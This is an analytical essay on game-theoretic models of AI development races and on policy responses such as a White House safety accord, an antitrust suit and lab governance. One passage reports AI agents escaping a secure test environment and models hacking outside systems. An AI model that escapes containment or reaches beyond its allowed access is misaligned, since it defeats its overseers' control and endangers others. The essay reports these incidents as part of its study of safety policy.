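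Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, and one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating a rival is worth e × s, because the AI works only with probability s. On the other side, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

e × s / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

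with s never above 1. If µ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which makes a disaster 50 percent likely. Five teams choose 0.2, and the probability rises to 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety.

In this race, the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent when the two teams can see each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

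Each team in this model chooses once, and the model doesn't include time. To judge whether a lab would accept a delay, we need to know how much it would lose by waiting a month.

### The racing hurdle

The racing hurdle is the minimum value a month of delay must have for a competing lab to accept it. Gan measures the value of a month's delay, V, by how much cumulative hazard would fall if every lab took one more month.

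In Gan's model, each of N labs has a stake B that it keeps if no catastrophe occurs, and one lab also wins a commercial prize Π. The share of the industry's total value that depends on winning is

π = Π / (Π + N × B)

Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against a rival by e^κ, where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and κ is the contest sensitivity. Gan uses 0.075 for κ, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two equal rivals then wins 55 percent of the time instead of a third.

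Now suppose one lab waits a month and the others don't. It receives its payoff a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate r. It also becomes less likely to win. Starting from an equal chance of 1/N, the delay lowers its expected payoff by a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N. In return, the danger from its own models falls, but its rivals' models are as dangerous as before, so the hazard that threatens it falls by only V/N. The lab accepts the delay if

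V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing hurdle:

V ≥ N·r + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and half of the industry's value dependent on the prize, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percent a month.

Under a common rule, all the labs wait together, so no lab's odds of winning change. Each lab loses only r from the delay and benefits from the whole fall in hazard. The hurdle is then 0.25 percent, one thirty-third of what it is without the rule.

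| Situation | Hurdle per month | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

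The common rule maximizes the labs' own combined payoff and ignores harm to anyone else. Even selfish labs would therefore prefer 69 months to 18 if they could hold one another to it.

### What the assumed speed decides

Gan assumed both the 18 months and that three labs would spend half their compute on capability research, then chose κ to fit. At a 50 percent share, a month is worth 8.3 percent. The discount rate and each lab's neglect of the danger it creates for others account for 0.75 points of that, so Gan attributed the remaining 7.5 to the contest. Nobody has measured κ or π, and the fit determines only their product.

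The 8.3 percent hurdle is therefore what labs would have to believe if they really race that fast despite that much danger. If Gan instead assumes a racing share of 25 percent, the catastrophe probability is 66 percent, and with a share of 75 percent it is 79 percent.

The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the common rule's. If the chance is below 11.8 percent, no value of κ fits, apparently because labs would choose to race at least that fast even without a prize for arriving early. Gan notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5 to 10 percent, though those are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff.

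We can be fairly confident that competing labs would go faster than the same labs under a common rule, since every race model discussed here allows for that. The 51-month gap is much less certain.

### Where optimism enters

Optimism can raise the hurdle by making the prize look bigger. In the baseline, the prize is worth three times a lab's stake. If labs believed it was worth nine times their stake, π would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 and the hurdle would rise to 12 percent. They would then put all their compute into capability research except the 5 percent for safety. If the prize were worth the same as the stake, the hurdle would be 4.5 percent, research would take about 8 percent of compute, and the takeoff would last about 29 months.

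General enthusiasm about AI doesn't by itself speed up the race. If everyone doubles their forecasts of both the prize and the stake, π and the hurdle stay the same. The race speeds up when labs expect the winner to take a larger share of the market, which a bigger market alone doesn't imply.

Labs may also become more convinced that arriving first decides who wins. If a year's lead multiplied the odds of winning by six instead of 2.5, the takeoff would shrink to 14.6 months. If it multiplied them by only about 1.6, the takeoff would again last about 29 months.

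These effects of π and κ follow from Gan's equations, but the claim that a spending boom raises either of them is an inference. It is plausible because the heads of Alphabet and Meta have defended their budgets by saying that building too little is the greater risk, which makes most sense if a company that falls behind can't catch up.

The model leaves out fixed payments and doesn't count customer revenue in a lab's payoff, so no lab in it can run out of money. A real lab may owe several billion dollars a month for compute and could go bankrupt. If each month of delay carried a 1 percent chance of bankruptcy, the effect in Gan's formula would be like raising r from 0.25 to 1.25 percent, and the hurdle would rise from 8.3 to about 11.3 percent.

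But the same payments could slow research if the lab met them by selling more of its compute to customers. That would work if customers were content with existing models. If they switched to whichever lab had the newest model, the lab would have to keep racing to release new models so it could pay its bills.

### When shared danger restrains a race

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that high enough risk can stop two profit-seeking firms from racing forever, even without government involvement. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a complete pause) to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold.

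A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If both race, profits grow at α − β. If both move only as fast as safety, profits grow at g(α − β). Pacing is better for both when the hazard from racing exceeds the growth they give up:

hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

For example, suppose profits grow 4 percent a month when both firms race, and safety advances at half their top speed. Pacing lowers their profit growth by 2 percentage points a month, so they are better off pacing if racing carries an effective hazard above 2 percent a month.

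Fudenberg and Koh examine two equilibria, racing and pacing. Of these, only racing exists when the hazard is low, and only pacing exists when it is very high. In between, both are possible because a firm will race if it expects its rival to race and hold back if it expects restraint, so either expectation can fulfill itself.

Fudenberg and Koh differ from Gan mainly because one firm can achieve more alone in their model. The danger comes only from the more capable firm, so a leader can reduce it by pausing. The firms also watch each other, and the threat of a future race gives both a reason to hold back now. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, and a lab that slows down reduces only its own part of the danger.

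Secrecy weakens this restraint. The longer a firm can hide its internal progress before releasing a model, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is to sustain pacing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that, at high risk, its firms want to stop only if their rivals stop, and when they cannot monitor one another well, each holds out in the hope that the other will give way.

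This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information made a race more dangerous. But the teams in their model move only once, so all they can do with information about a rival is decide how many precautions to drop. Labs make decisions over years and can respond to what competitors do, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide to transparency between them.

### When shared danger makes no difference

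*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two players each decide when to deploy a powerful AI. The first to deploy gets almost everything, but both suffer if the AI causes a catastrophe.

Suppose deployment has a 50 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100 and a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses 1,000. The player who deploys first can expect 50 − 500 = −450. The player who waits and lets the other deploy can expect −500. Going first is better by 50, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. If each player would lose 10,000 in the catastrophe, the figures would be −4,950 and −5,000, and going first would still be better by 50. The loss from the catastrophe cancels out, so making it larger doesn't deter anyone.

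Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss. A worse catastrophe enlarges this region, because more deployments carry an expected loss while the incentive to go first stays the same. Tan also expects smaller disasters to have little deterrent effect, since they don't reduce the prize for winning.

The result depends on a lab believing that its rival will deploy anyway, at the same risk. If waiting leads the rival to wait too, waiting does prevent the catastrophe, and the harm no longer cancels out when the lab compares deploying with waiting. Tan acknowledges that cooperation can be stable when players choose before a race begins, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in 2025, but describes a race already under way.

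The assumption that the loser gets nothing also describes the AI industry poorly so far, since OpenAI and Anthropic have each reached quarterly revenues of about $10 billion or more. It might fit a final stage in which one system could give its owner a lasting military or economic advantage. Labs that expect such a stage could begin to act on Tan's logic well before it arrives.

The race models also give somewhat different results for the effect of adding competitors. According to Gan, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found in 2026 that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own compute, and the hurdle rises. That result assumes that the industry's total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may race less hard as their number grows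 beyond three, although total risk still rises with each added lab up to five, the most Gan tested.

### An experiment on falling behind

Almost all of this is theory, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with human participants. Players were paired and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

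Players who won or tied risked a setback at the end, and the risk rose with their share of Unsafe choices. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, but they found no difference. Players' general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

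The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players copied their opponents. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high, other things equal. Players who chose Unsafe first also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). Being ahead no longer lowered the odds after a player had chosen Unsafe. The researchers searched for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so a follow-up study should test them with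 new participants.

The experiment applies only partly to AI labs. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in the race models a catastrophe hurts everyone. A lab that can pass much of the danger on to others has less reason to be careful than these players did. However, companies have boards, lawyers and months to decide, which may make them more careful. Every pair also competed under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without a race. Its most useful finding for AI labs is probably that players copied each other. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's picture of firms that respond to each other and suggests that visible restraint by one lab might encourage others.

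### What a bust does to the race

If a bust left two labs instead of three, the hurdle in Gan's model would fall from 8.3 to 5.0 percent, the takeoff would lengthen to 27.7 months, and the catastrophe probability would drop from 75 to 53 percent. This comparison assumes the third lab's compute disappears too, but after a real bankruptcy, competitors would probably rent its chips. If the two survivors split them and kept the same research share, the takeoff would last about 25 months. Most of the gain would remain, provided the assumptions about competition hold.

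The survivors might also value winning differently. A bust makes labs race less only if it lowers the value of winning by a larger proportion than the value of staying in business. If a crash cut the expected prize by two thirds but did not change the value of being one of several successful labs, the hurdle would fall to 4.5 percent. If investors instead decided that only the market leader could survive, so that the prize fell by half and the value of the other labs' stakes fell by three quarters, the hurdle would rise to about 10.8 percent, although everyone expected to make less money.

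Companies short of money would look for other customers. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes a scenario in which US AI companies lay off staff, raise prices and turn to defense and national security contracts. These contracts could give labs enough steady income to delay a risky model. But military work is often secret, and hidden progress makes it harder for rivals to trust one another.

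Chatham House also expects that Chinese companies could gain from a US crash, because they have both state and private funding and offer cheaper open models. They might win many customers in developing countries. However, the scenario starts from the claim that language model performance had plateaued, which later measurements have made outdated. Chinese companies could also win customers without taking the lead in capability, though a deep enough cut in US research budgets could narrow the gap.

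A smaller gap between the countries could make both race harder. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race toward superintelligence, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The temptation to cut corners is greatest when the states are nearly level. When one is clearly ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up. If both consider a catastrophe sufficiently worse than losing, each pauses out of self-interest. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence, but the model also has conditions under which both states race.

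The danger may be smaller if China isn't trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. A US government that responded to a crash by treating AI as a security emergency could provoke China.

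### One lab's restraint

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow capability development so that safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI soon expressed support, though each could in principle have slowed down alone.

Gan's model suggests that one lab slowing down alone would help, but much less than a common rule. If one of three labs cut its research share from 50 percent to the 0.06 percent required by the common rule, its rivals would cut theirs only to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. A more realistic cut to 10 percent would lower the probability to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three labs made the same cut.

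In the baseline of Gan's model, the other labs would not respond to a small slowdown by one lab. If the prize were smaller relative to a lab's stake, they would speed up, because the labs in the model do not imitate one another as the players in the experiment did.

Labs sometimes stop on their own. A September headline in Fortune said OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents again escaped a secure test environment. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published days later, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A lab that pauses after a visible failure may still refuse to slow down for a predicted one.

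### Sharing the prize or the findings

One of Tan's two proposals for weakening the reason to go first is to hold a company liable if it deploys an unsafe AI, so that a catastrophe no longer costs both players equally. In Tan's model, the liability must be twice the cost of the catastrophe to each player. No company could pay that much after a disaster that cost more than the company was worth, but Tan argues that the prospect of liability could still deter careless deployment.

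The other is to share the prize. If Gan's three labs agreed in advance to divide half of it equally, π would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The takeoff would last about 29 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49 percent. This would work only if the labs believed the winner would pay, which is doubtful if winning brings enough power to ignore a contract.

Publishing every capability finding immediately would go further. No lab could get ahead, and each would face the full danger of its own research because that research would advance everyone's models. In Gan's model, labs would then slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real open-source releases, however, come late and omit private research. They also give dangerous capabilities to foreign rivals and possibly to criminals, a risk the model doesn't include.

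### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page text calls for four layers of control at each company: internal monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

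Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties and leaves legislation for later, saying "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu reports that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

The accord does not limit how fast labs develop AI. Each lab still gains as much from arriving first, so Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centers at the same event. He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

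The audits could still make development safer. If they led every lab to raise the share of compute it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the catastrophe probability in Gan's model would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. In the model, labs respond to the lower danger by racing faster, raising research from 50 to 75 percent of compute. Without that response, the probability would fall further. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel roughly a quarter to a third of the benefit.

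Gan's model may understate the accord's benefits. Outside auditors learn what labs have built internally, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model that kind of knowledge makes restraint easier to sustain. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results or show them to competitors, so the audits would have this effect only if labs also agreed to share the results.

### The antitrust suit

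A common rule would require the labs to act together, and US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The alleged coordination took place largely on September 12, when Amodei published his proposal and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed.

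The plaintiffs also cite the July statement by lab employees, who described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accept that a company may slow down by itself or ask the government for regulation or an exemption, but they object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

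These are allegations, and the plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement. Public statements of support for an idea are weaker evidence than a plan setting out who will slow down and by how much. Good intentions might not protect any such plan. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected that defense.

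Shared safety standards are easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to limit speed. Gan notes that the Justice Department weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying joint research and standard-setting instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption to begin.

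The plaintiffs' position leaves the labs free to slow down one at a time, which achieves the least in Gan's model. A government limit on every lab's research would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the restraint would come from law and not from a private deal. It would also bind labs that would otherwise break a voluntary pledge. At the common rule's slow pace, another month of delay is worth only 0.25 percent, far below the racing hurdle, so each lab would gain by breaking its promise.

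### Protection from investors

Shareholders who want growth could punish a lab for delaying a model. Basu reports that on the day of the accord, Altman said OpenAI would put off its public listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", even as the company sought at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic chose to go public, and warned in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

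Anthropic has two protections against pressure from shareholders. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. And the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't replace most of the directors for holding back a profitable model. But when Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

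This structure could lower one lab's racing hurdle. A board that cared about everyone its models endanger, not only the company's own losses, would count all the hazard its research adds instead of a third. In Gan's formula, the lab would then accept a month of delay worth 2.75 percent instead of requiring 8.3 percent. If all three labs did the same, research would fall to 3.1 percent of compute and the probability of catastrophe to 33 percent. But the trust governs only Anthropic, and its trustees might decide that staying ahead of less careful rivals serves the public best.

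The trust also doesn't protect Anthropic from creditors. The company must keep paying lenders and data center owners during a delay, even though they don't elect its directors. If revenue fell short, Anthropic would have to persuade new investors to fund the delay.
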